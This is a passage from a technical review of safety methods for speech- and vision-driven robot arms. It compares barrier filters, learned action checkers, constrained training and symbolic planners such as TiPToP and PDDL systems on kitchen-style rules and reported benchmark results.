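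Any guarantee depends on how accurate the formula is. In simulated encounters, the learned sidewalk formula flagged 52 percent of 1,696 contacts with people and also 22 percent of the periods without contact. The shield was tested on driving and navigation, not on robot arms. An arm has far more than four possible movements, so a shield for π0.5 would have to choose among a sample of action chunks, and every chunk in the sample might break the rule.

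### Checks learned from examples

Some rules, such as not spilling water from a pan, have no simple formula, because spilling depends on how full the pan is, how fast it moves and how sharply it turns. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that learn the function h from data such as camera images. If the training signal comes from a classifier that outputs only "spilled" or "not spilled", h hardly changes until water leaves the pan, so the filter can't distinguish a slightly risky command from a very risky one before then. A signal that changes gradually gives the filter time to slow the arm. A filter can also be too cautious, as in one of the paper's examples, where it prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting a bag.

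Other systems use no formula. Pre-VLA (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a network that classifies each action chunk as valid or invalid before the robot executes it. Its training labels come from a critic, another network that predicts future reward. Chunks that come shortly before a failure, such as a collision or a dropped object, receive an extra penalty.

In a test on about 100,000 chunks, Pre-VLA passed 2.0 percent of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9 percent of the valid ones. Each check took about 184 milliseconds. When Pre-VLA rejects a chunk, the robot model generates another, up to a total of five. This raised the average success rate on LIBERO from 30.8 to 37.6 percent. Choosing at random among several chunks brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from Pre-VLA's judgements rather than the extra attempts. The average time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

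A 2 percent pass rate for invalid chunks gives less protection than it seems to. If a model proposes 20 invalid chunks during a long task and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 33 percent. The checker is also off for the first 20 steps of each task. If all five candidates fail the check, the robot still executes the one with the best predicted outcome.

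*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a much faster checker with fewer than a million parameters. π0.5 generates two action chunks, the checker predicts which is more likely to lead to success, and the robot executes that one. The training data for each simulated task consisted of 100 earlier runs, labelled only as successes or failures. The checker added 5.4 percent to the time per decision and raised the success rate from 78.8 to 82.3 percent in simulation. On a real arm, the success rate rose from 44.7 to 67.3 percent over 150 trials for each method. GPT-6 Astra, in the same role, took 7.4 seconds per decision in simulation and did no better.

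These results support using learned checkers to complete more tasks, but not to enforce a rule. The checker of Hsieh and colleagues always picks one of the two chunks, even if both are bad, and it doesn't receive the instruction. Its success labels, like the success rates of most benchmarks, don't account for the path of the pan. Pre-VLA receives the instruction, but its labels measure progress and failure on the benchmark's tasks, so a near miss with the laptop could count as valid.

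### Training the model to avoid violations

Developers can also try to build a constraint into the robot model. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, does this with reinforcement learning. A general form of such training is:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ b

Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if the pan comes within 20 centimetres of the laptop and 0 otherwise, and the limit b on the average cost is 0.01. A model that breaks the rule in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint, because the limit applies to the average and doesn't guarantee that the pan will stay away from the laptop in any particular run.

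Many versions replace the limit with a penalty, so greater success can outweigh reduced safety. Suppose a direct path succeeds 95 percent of the time and breaks the rule 10 percent of the time, while a detour succeeds 90 percent of the time and never breaks it. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.3 for breaking the rule, the direct path scores 0.92 and the detour 0.90, so training favours the direct path. A penalty of 1 would favour the detour. Hu and colleagues accept that this training improves safety, but they object that it treats safety as a soft objective and that nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is running.

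Unlike a filter, training can teach the robot to take care with its elbow or with an object in its gripper, and it adds no computation when the robot moves. Agarwal regards fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations as a complement to a filter. The fine-tuned model should produce fewer dangerous commands, while the filter can handle a hazard that someone points out for the first time. Fine-tuning depends on demonstrations that include the hazard, and it suits permanent rules better than one-time requests. To follow a new spoken prohibition, the model would have to learn from many examples how prohibitions in general change a movement.

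### The ordering rule needs a memory

None of these methods enforces "turn the stove off, then take the pan" as it stands. A barrier filter can do so if a programmer adds a stored fact m, which starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 once a detector reports that the stove is off. While m is 0, the filter keeps the gripper at least 5 centimetres from the pan:

h = (distance from gripper to pan) − 0.05

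The filter drops this condition when m becomes 1. The stored fact is the same as "seen-off", which the method of Mantenoglou and colleagues would add to the PDDL domain. An engineer who started with distances and speeds therefore has to add both a symbol and a detector that connects it to the kitchen.

The detector has to be very reliable, because a single false report permanently lifts the constraint on the pan. Suppose a camera system wrongly reports "off" in one frame out of a thousand and processes 20 frames a second. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report within 30 seconds is about 45 percent. Requiring several "off" reports in a row would reduce the risk, as would a sensor on the knob.

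The other methods would also need changes to enforce the order:

| Method | Why it doesn't enforce the order as it stands | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance during generation | Ten commands cover about half a second, too short to include both the knob and the pan | The stored fact and a detector |
| STL shield | EvoPlan's grammar has "always" and "eventually" but no "until" | An "until" operator or the stored fact, and detectors for the stove and the pan |
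| Pre-VLA | Its labels come from predicted reward, not from a stated order | Examples labelled by order, and a record of earlier events |
| Checker of Hsieh and colleagues | On the real arm, its memory covers about 1.6 seconds of movement | A longer memory and labels for the order |
| Safety training | It limits how often violations occur on average | A cost for moving the pan early, and a way for the model to tell whether the stove has been off |

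A stricter rule, that the robot must never lift the pan while the stove is lit, needs no memory, because a filter could enforce it from the current positions of the knob and the pan. The filter would still need the detector, and the rule would have to apply only to lifting. Otherwise, someone who relit the stove after the pan had reached the sink would trigger a false alarm.

A filter can block actions that come in the wrong order, but it can't put them in the right order. If the network keeps sending the gripper toward the pan while the stove is on, the filter holds the gripper 5 centimetres away, and the robot may stay there until someone intervenes, because the filter can't turn the stove off. A planner with the same rule would put turn-off(stove) first. To get the same result with the filter, a programmer would have to make it request a new movement with a different instruction, and choosing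 that instruction is a small piece of planning.

Each additional rule like this needs its own stored fact and detector. A programmer who adds facts for the stove, the pan, the sink and the refrigerator door has written much of a PDDL state, but not yet the actions a planner needs to use it.

### Turning a spoken prohibition into a constraint

A filter for the laptop rule must be given the two objects to keep apart and the minimum distance between them. In AEGIS, a vision-language model takes the typed instruction and a camera image and names the one obstacle that seems most likely to get in the way. This may not be the object the speaker mentioned, since a bottle could be closer to the robot's path than the laptop. Agarwal's filter also starts with an object named by a vision-language model. In 6 of 624 episodes, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong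 object.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, describes a more general design with two loops. The fast loop applies a barrier filter. The slower one, which runs about once a second, uses a language model to translate a person's intentions into signal temporal logic. The translation starts from written natural language, which a speech-to-action model doesn't produce.

A speech recogniser running alongside the direct model could supply the text, but the constraint would arrive late. Nan and colleagues measured 217 milliseconds for transcription, and Agarwal measured about 1,150 milliseconds for naming the hazard and 460 for locating it. The hardware differed, but together these steps would take about 1.8 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second could travel 45 centimetres. Waiting for the constraint would add far more time than the direct model saves by leaving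 out the transcript. A recognition error would also be hard to notice, because if the recogniser missed the clause about the laptop, the robot would move without that rule.

Park and colleagues' filter, KNOWS, needs no words because it treats everything except the robot's current target as an obstacle. It identifies the target from the attention values of π0.5, where one attention head, a small part of a layer, reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Reading these values takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter, including object tracking, takes 49 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run at every command. When obstacles moved, collisions occurred in an average of 27 percent of episodes, compared with 71 percent for a filter that located a single obstacle only at the start.

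The same approach could work with Speech-π0.5, though an engineer would have to check that the same attention head still identifies the target after the speech training. It would give the laptop some protection even if nobody mentioned it, but KNOWS would treat the laptop like a sponge, with no special 20-centimetre limit. KNOWS also relies on the network's choice of target, so if the network misinterpreted the request and reached for the laptop, the filter would remove the laptop from its list of obstacles.

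To enforce what the speaker actually said, some part of the system has to turn the sound into a record that a filter can use:

```
rule:      keep apart
objects:   pan, laptop
distance:  0.20 m
ends when: pan is in the sink
```

A model that accepts audio could write this record without first transcribing the whole request. The experiments described here don't test that, because the robots received typed instructions or none. The record leaves out the stove and every step of the movement, so it is not a plan. But the robot could read it aloud before picking up the pan, and the cook could correct the object or the distance.

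## Systems that keep a plan: designs, gains and costs

Engineers have to add stored facts to a speech-to-action model one at a time before a filter can enforce the order of the steps involving the stove and the pan. A hybrid pipeline has these facts from the start, along with the actions that change them. In 2026, two research groups tested whether a plan also helps a robot finish its tasks by giving the same tasks to a planning system and a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

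### Towers of Hanoi with and without a planner

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot arm and a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The robot must move a stack of blocks from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. It may also use a middle platform. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take 15.

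An end-to-end version of π0 received one typed command, "Play Towers of Hanoi", for the whole game. It had to learn the rules from 300 recorded episodes, half complete three-block games and half starting from random legal positions. A planner-guided version learned from commands for single steps, such as "Pick the blue block". In the test, it received the steps of a perfect plan one at a time, each after the simulator confirmed the previous step.

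The neuro-symbolic system combines a PDDL planner with a learned skill for each action. Its training data were 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and placing it, none of which showed a complete game. Software arranged the demonstrations into a graph of states, merged equivalent states and derived a PDDL domain from the graph. In the test, a classical planner found the steps and an object detector located the blocks. Small diffusion models, which turn random noise into movement much as flow matching does, then controlled the arm.

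| | End-to-end π0 | Planner-guided π0 | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success on three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success on four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Training the end-to-end model took 19 kilowatt-hours, about 80 times the 0.24 kilowatt-hours used to train the neuro-symbolic system. The 19 kilowatt-hours exclude π0's original training. Including it would widen the gap, although that training also supports everything else π0 can do.

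Most of the neuro-symbolic system's advantage in the three-block result seems to come from more accurate skills rather than planning. If moves were independent, a robot that succeeds at 87 percent of single moves would complete seven in a row 38 percent of the time (0.87⁷), which is close to the end-to-end model's 34 percent. The same calculation gives 93 percent for the neuro-symbolic system. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the end-to-end model's failures mainly to inaccurate movements rather than to choosing the wrong step. The plan does help the skills indirectly, because each step names its objects and the skill receives only those objects' positions.

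The four-block game depends more on planning. By the same calculation, the end-to-end model should have finished about 12 percent of games, but it finished none. It appeared to repeat the movements of the three-block game, in which the top block goes first to the right platform, although with four blocks it has to go to the middle.

The planner-guided model received the correct command but still carried the block to the right. It completed this step only when it accidentally dropped the block over the middle platform. Duggan and colleagues had expected the guidance to help. They suggest that the variety of commands made the movements less precise, while the end-to-end model had partly memorised the three-block game.

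The puzzle also suits a symbolic planner unusually well, because it has few visible objects and fixed rules. The neuro-symbolic system's training data included state transitions labelled by a person and a record of which transitions were feasible, information the π0 models didn't have. The neuro-symbolic system received a goal state instead of a sentence, so the test didn't measure how well it understands spoken or typed requests. π0 was the only VLA in the comparison, and its training used a default setting meant for a different kind of action data. Duggan and colleagues report that correcting the setting did not change the overall pattern.

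In a separate test, three vision-language models had to write the plan from pictures of the start and the goal, with the rules in the prompt. GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84 percent of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, taking 63 seconds on average. The other two, small models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, produced no valid plans. GPT-5 is no longer current, and newer models may do better. A classical planner with a correct domain doesn't produce invalid plans for a puzzle like this.

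### Everyday requests on real robots

In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a planner of the same name on more ordinary tasks, such as packing snacks or sorting blocks by colour. Most trials used real arms. They compared the planner, which uses no robot training data, with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained on a further 350 hours of demonstrations on this type of robot.

TiPToP begins with one pair of images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model from Google, identifies the objects and writes the goal in symbols, for example On(crackers, tray). Other models estimate depth, outline each object and suggest grips. A task and motion planner then searches simultaneously for a list of steps and an exact path for the arm. If a drinks can blocks every grip on the crackers, the planner rejects the short plan and finds a longer one that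 moves the can first. The robot then follows the whole path without taking another image.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| One object, no distractions | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Other objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Requests that need interpretation, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All trials | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

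The planner's advantage was smaller when an outside team ran the robot than when its designers did. In the outside team's 75 real-world trials, TiPToP succeeded 42 times (56 percent) and π0.5-DROID 27 times (36 percent). In the designers' 40 trials, TiPToP succeeded 28 times (70 percent) and π0.5-DROID 9 times (22.5 percent). The two teams used different scenes, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but the outside team's figures are the safer estimate.

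The advantage of keeping a plan also depends on which VLA is used for comparison. On MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, TiPToP averaged 46.1 percent over nine tasks of picking up and placing objects, while π0.5-DROID averaged 13.6 percent and another VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, reached 41.3 percent. A model trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators reached 60.1 percent, so enough relevant training data can outweigh the advantage of a plan.

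Shen and colleagues could also trace TiPToP's failures to individual parts of the system. In a separate set of 173 trials, 55 failed. The cause was a bad grip in 31 cases, a wrong estimate of an object's shape in 13, a detection error in six and the planner in five. An engineer would therefore start with the grips, and could replace the grip model without retraining anything else.

### From a written sentence to a checked path

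The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) counts sentences, program code and geometric constraints as forms of planning, along with classical task plans. The looser forms can express more requests, but software can check less of what they contain.

The loosest form of plan is a sentence in ordinary language. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model in Physical Intelligence's π series. One network writes the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and a VLA turns it into movement. Unlike the action part of the original π0.5, this VLA also receives the full request, so the words about the laptop can still reach it. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, which might show how the hand grips the handle.

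A person can read a step, compare it with the picture and object to it, or supply the steps themselves. Ai and colleagues coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and such instructions can later train the network that writes the steps. But a program can do little with a sentence beyond searching it for words like "stove". No program checks the order of the steps, the meaning of each one or the path of the arm before the VLA acts.

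OmniAct, by Shi and colleagues, is stricter because its planner must choose each action from a fixed list and fill in named fields. For the kitchen, a step might be:

```
action:  pick_and_place
item:    pan
source:  stove
target:  sink
```

Software can reject an unknown action or a missing destination. However, the list gives no preconditions, so the format allows this step to come before the stove is off. OmniAct's planner also returns one step at a time and then observes the result, which helps it adapt but leaves no complete plan for a cook to approve.

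*NS-VLA* (2026) keeps the whole plan as an ordered list of actions, such as pick, place and close, with a pointer to the current one. The pointer advances only when a neural classifier and a symbolic check on the gripper agree. This should stop the robot from heading for the sink with an empty hand. The gripper check would not show whether the stove is off, because the gripper looks the same whether or not the robot managed to turn the knob.

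Program code can add conditions. A language model might write:

```
turn_off("stove")
if is_off("stove"):
    pick_and_place("pan", "stove", "sink")
else:
    ask("The stove is still on. Should I try again?")
```

A program can check that the code calls only permitted functions, and an engineer can run both branches in simulation. Unrestricted loops make checking harder, since no method can determine for every program whether it will finish. The code also relies on is_off, which may be a model that interprets camera images and makes mistakes.

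*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA task graphs, which come closer to a formal plan. A graph records which steps depend on others, which may follow next and where the procedure branches, while a memory keeps track of completed steps. The two applications are clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. Software could use such a graph to check that the stove step comes before the pan step, even if nobody had defined what each action changes.

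PDDL also defines how each action changes the state, so a validator can simulate the whole plan. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies these rules while a language model is still writing the plan. At each step, the model can choose only actions whose preconditions hold in the simulated state. With this restriction and a search over possible plans, models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly from images. A vision-language model still has to supply the initial state, and learned skills control the arm.

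TiPToP also checks the arm's path for collisions before the arm moves. It would treat the laptop as an obstacle, although someone would have to add the 20-centimetre margin. But its original goal language has only one relation, On, so the kitchen request would become On(pan, sink), which leaves out the stove, the word "then" and the distance rule.

| Form of the plan | Example | What software can check before the arm moves | What passes unchecked |
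|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | π0.7 (Ai and colleagues) | Individual words | Meaning, order and path |
| Action from a fixed list | OmniAct (Shi and colleagues) | Permitted actions and complete fields | Order and path |
| Program code | The kitchen program above | Permitted functions and simulated branches | Path, and the accuracy of tests such as is_off |
| PDDL with learned skills | Neuro-symbolic system (Duggan and colleagues) | Preconditions, order, goal and stated constraints | Path, and whether each skill has its stated effect |
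| Symbolic plan with a planned path | TiPToP (Shen and colleagues) | Steps towards the goal, and collisions with known objects | Slipping grips, and objects that move later |

### Planning from speech and other sounds

None of these forms requires a transcript, but OmniAct's planner uses one. Its results therefore show what a written plan can add to a spoken request, but not whether access to the audio would improve the plan.

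The hardest of OmniAct's 40 real-world tasks combine speech, a web service, household devices and physical work. In one, the robot looks up how to organise dishes, turns on a light, puts bowls into baskets and reports back. With an arm, OmniAct completed 50.0 percent of these tasks and the best other method completed 43.8 percent. With a wheeled robot, the figures were 54.2 and 37.5 percent. Each robot had only eight tasks with three attempts at each, so chance could explain the smaller gap. The best other method on the wheeled robot was Code as Policies, which writes one program at the start. OmniAct revises its plan after each step, so the comparison doesn't show that structured steps are better than code.

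OmniAct completed about 80 percent of the subtasks in this group, so one failed step often caused an otherwise successful task to fail. In a test of OmniAct's camera monitor on ten successful and ten failed movements, the model that Shi and colleagues chose detected every failure but misclassified two successes as failures. Each check took 0.47 seconds on two H100 processors. Ten failures are too few to show that the monitor is reliable, because a true miss rate of 26 percent would still be compatible with the result.

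A robot also has to keep following a spoken rule long after hearing it. Shi and colleagues built long interaction histories in which someone states a preference early, such as "no sugar", and much later asks for something flavoured. OmniAct's memory system satisfied both requests in 67 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the scenario, compared with 47 to 67 percent when the planner received the full history. Even in the best scenario, the robot would ignore the earlier rule in about 13 percent of cases. A constraint in a PDDL domain file applies to every plan, however long ago someone stated it.

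The sound-triggered planner of Ju and colleagues receives sound directly and can get most of what it needs for a plan from sound alone. With only sound, it chose the right skills for moving a noisy object in 98.30 percent of episodes, almost as often as with both sound and a camera image, compared with 52.31 percent with only the image.

But recognising these sounds is much easier than understanding a sentence. The planner is a small network that predicts which of 18 kinds of object is making the noise, and that prediction largely determines the plan. It was tested on new recordings of the kinds of sound it was trained on. Without special training, Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general model that also accepts speech, chose the right plan in 88.56 percent of the object-moving episodes but only 39.42 percent of those that involved opening or closing something.

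When two sounds occurred simultaneously, the planner's accuracy fell to 69.50 percent, even though it received an order of priority, and the robot completed 7.75 percent of episodes. With the correct plan and the positions of the targets, the robot completed 19.00 percent. Better listening would help in this setting, but the skills would still fail most of the time.

### Tone and identity as fields in a step

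A planner that hears the voice can record more than the action. For an urgent version of the kitchen request, it might write:

| Step | Speaker | Tone | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn_off(stove) | Anna | Urgent | Fast |
| pick(pan) | Anna | Urgent | Normal |
| place(pan, sink) | Anna | Urgent | Slow |

The alarm in Anna's voice is a reason for the robot to reach the stove quickly, but not to rush across the kitchen with a hot pan. A planner can make this distinction because it sets the speed of each step separately. A cook can also see how the system interpreted the tone and correct that interpretation.

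The prompt for π0.7 can already specify speed. Ai and colleagues label each training episode with its length, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5. They also mark segments in which the robot made a mistake. An operator can then ask for a fast, high-quality movement without mistakes. The Speech-π0.5 data do not link tone to movement, but a separate tone classifier could make up for this by choosing the length label, without any new robot demonstrations. However, that label describes a whole episode, so the model might need further training to follow a different speed at each step.

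Speaker identity can become part of the plan's formal rules. The VLAS experiments already showed that a voice lookup can help both direct and text-based models. In PDDL, an action for lighting the stove could require permission:

```
(:action turn-on
  :parameters (?a - appliance ?s - person)
  :precondition (and (off ?a) (hand-free)
                     (asked-by ?s ?a) (may-use ?s ?a))
  :effect (and (lit ?a) (not (off ?a))))
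```

If the voice module identifies Ben, the system adds asked-by(Ben, stove) to the initial state. If the state doesn't also include may-use(Ben, stove), the validator rejects the plan. A speech-to-action model could learn to refuse Ben's request, but an engineer could not read this rule in the model's weights or prove that the model always follows it.

These fields are only as reliable as the classifiers that fill them. In Billa's tests, the best systems identified the speaker's emotion correctly in about half of the clips. A tone label should therefore be able to change the speed of a movement, but not cancel a safety rule. For example, a distance filter could slow the pan near the laptop even if the plan set the speed to "fast".

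### Writing the domain and living with its limits

Adding one skill to a planner can take fairly little work. Shen and colleagues extended TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard in less than a day. They wrote a planning action, a controller for the strokes and two new facts, and extended the prompt that translates requests into goals. A household robot would need many such additions, and each new skill can interact with the old ones. After a robot learns to fill a pan with water, for example, the action for carrying a pan may need a new precondition.

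Researchers are trying to automate this work. Duggan and colleagues' system derived its domain from 50 demonstrations whose transitions people had labelled. *PDDL-ART* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write PDDL descriptions from a demonstration. The paper compares this with NL2Plan, in which a language model writes the domain in six stages and checks a different aspect at each.

A mistake in a learned domain is more serious than a mistake in one plan. If the learning program's data included no failed attempt to turn a knob with a full hand, the program might omit the precondition that the hand must be free. The validator would then accept every later plan that makes this error. A person who takes the time to read the domain can find the omission more easily than in a network.

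Newer systems are also limited to a fixed list of actions. The only physical action OmniAct's arm can perform is picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. TiPToP could not attempt the benchmark tasks that involve opening and closing things. When a request requires an action that isn't on the list, the planner should report this, but a language model may instead choose the closest action available.

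A short list of actions also offers some protection, because a robot without an action for lighting a burner cannot plan to light one. A VLA has no such list, so developers have to test it to find out which movements it can produce.

### When the camera supplies false facts

Symbols turn uncertain observations into definite statements. A vision model that assigns a 60 percent probability to the stove being off may write off(stove), leaving the planner with no record of the uncertainty. A VLA works from the images throughout the task and may retain some of this uncertainty, but people can't easily read it.

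TiPToP similarly simplifies shapes. By default, it wraps each object in a convex hull, the smallest shape around it without any hollows, so a banana becomes a solid shape with its inner curve filled in. In simulation, TiPToP failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in nine.

These enlarged shapes can also make objects that are close but not touching seem to overlap before the robot moves. Shen and colleagues set the planner to ignore such overlaps and gradually relax the collision limits when it can't find a path. This makes the robot more useful but weakens the check. An engineer who added the laptop rule would have to exempt it from this relaxation, or the planner might reduce the 20 centimetres to find a path.

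Another problem is that the planner can't account for objects the camera hasn't seen, such as a laptop behind a cereal box. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026), the robot searches for hidden objects before it plans. In a simulated kitchen, it opens doors and lifts objects out of the way, and a vision-language model then decides whether to plan, search further or stop. The robot may not take steps that are hard to undo, such as heating food, until the model has decided to plan.

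When the task was to make chicken soup with a carrot and there was no carrot, the system could stop instead of planning as if there were one. When the ingredients were there, it completed more soups than a planner without the search. The experiments assume that the robot detects every visible object without error, so they test how it handles missing facts but not false ones. The decision to stop comes from a vision-language model and has no formal guarantee.

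### Waiting for the plan

Planning takes much longer than transcription. TiPToP spent 7.0 seconds on perception and planning before it moved a packet of crackers, and 20.5 seconds before a longer packing task. By comparison, the roughly 0.2 seconds Speech-π0.5 saves by leaving out the transcript hardly matter.

Once it starts moving, the robot can make up the time it spent planning. In successful trials of the cracker task, TiPToP took 14.9 seconds in total and π0.5-DROID took 32.2, partly because π0.5-DROID, a VLA, often hovered or repeated a grip. On the packing task, TiPToP took 47.0 seconds and π0.5-DROID took 53.4. Over six timed scenes, TiPToP was faster in five and equal in one.

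Some requests need a quick start as well as a short total time. Seven seconds without movement is a long wait if a pot is boiling over, and a person who shouts "Stop!" needs an immediate response. A hybrid robot should handle such words with a separate fast response that bypasses the planner.

Planning everything in advance also makes TiPToP slow to respond to changes. If someone moves the laptop after the first image, the arm continues along a path that was safe for the laptop's old position. Shen and colleagues propose taking new images and planning again after each object, which would catch more changes but add waiting. π0.5-DROID can respond sooner because it runs at 15 steps per second and receives new images as it works.

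### Tasks that a list of steps describes poorly

A plan for folding a shirt could contain the single action fold(shirt). A validator could check that the shirt is on the table beforehand and record it as folded afterwards, but the difficult part is the folding itself. The cloth changes shape with every touch, and the right movement depends on where each wrinkle and sleeve is. Splitting the action into fold(left-sleeve) and fold(right-sleeve) helps only a little. Ai and colleagues point out that it is hard even to describe in words how a neatly folded T-shirt looks.

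Such tasks provide the best evidence for learned control. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can fold laundry, operate an espresso machine, fold boxes and peel vegetables without extra training for each task. They say it operates the espresso machine as well as specialised models refined through reinforcement learning. It also folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry demonstrations, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. These results come from the company's own tests, but neither TiPToP nor the Hanoi system attempts anything similar.

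Learned control also has an advantage in simpler tasks when a grip fails. When the task was to put several red cubes on a plate, π0.5-DROID succeeded in all five trials and TiPToP in one, because TiPToP could not retry a failed grip. More than half of TiPToP's traced failures were bad grips, and a second attempt would have fixed many of them.

This evidence supports learning the movements more than it supports leaving out the plan. π0.7 can work from written steps and pictures of the next goal, and its developers present both as improvements, so its success with laundry doesn't show that a robot works better without producing a plan.

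Shen and colleagues suggest using VLAs as skills inside a planner. A VLA could open a drawer, TiPToP could pack it, and the VLA could close it. For the kitchen request, a VLA could turn the stove knob, where contact matters most, and a motion planner could carry the pan along a path it has checked against the laptop. Someone would still have to define when the VLA may start and what it should achieve. The VLA might also fail to follow the step it receives, as the Hanoi experiment showed, so the robot would still need execution monitoring.
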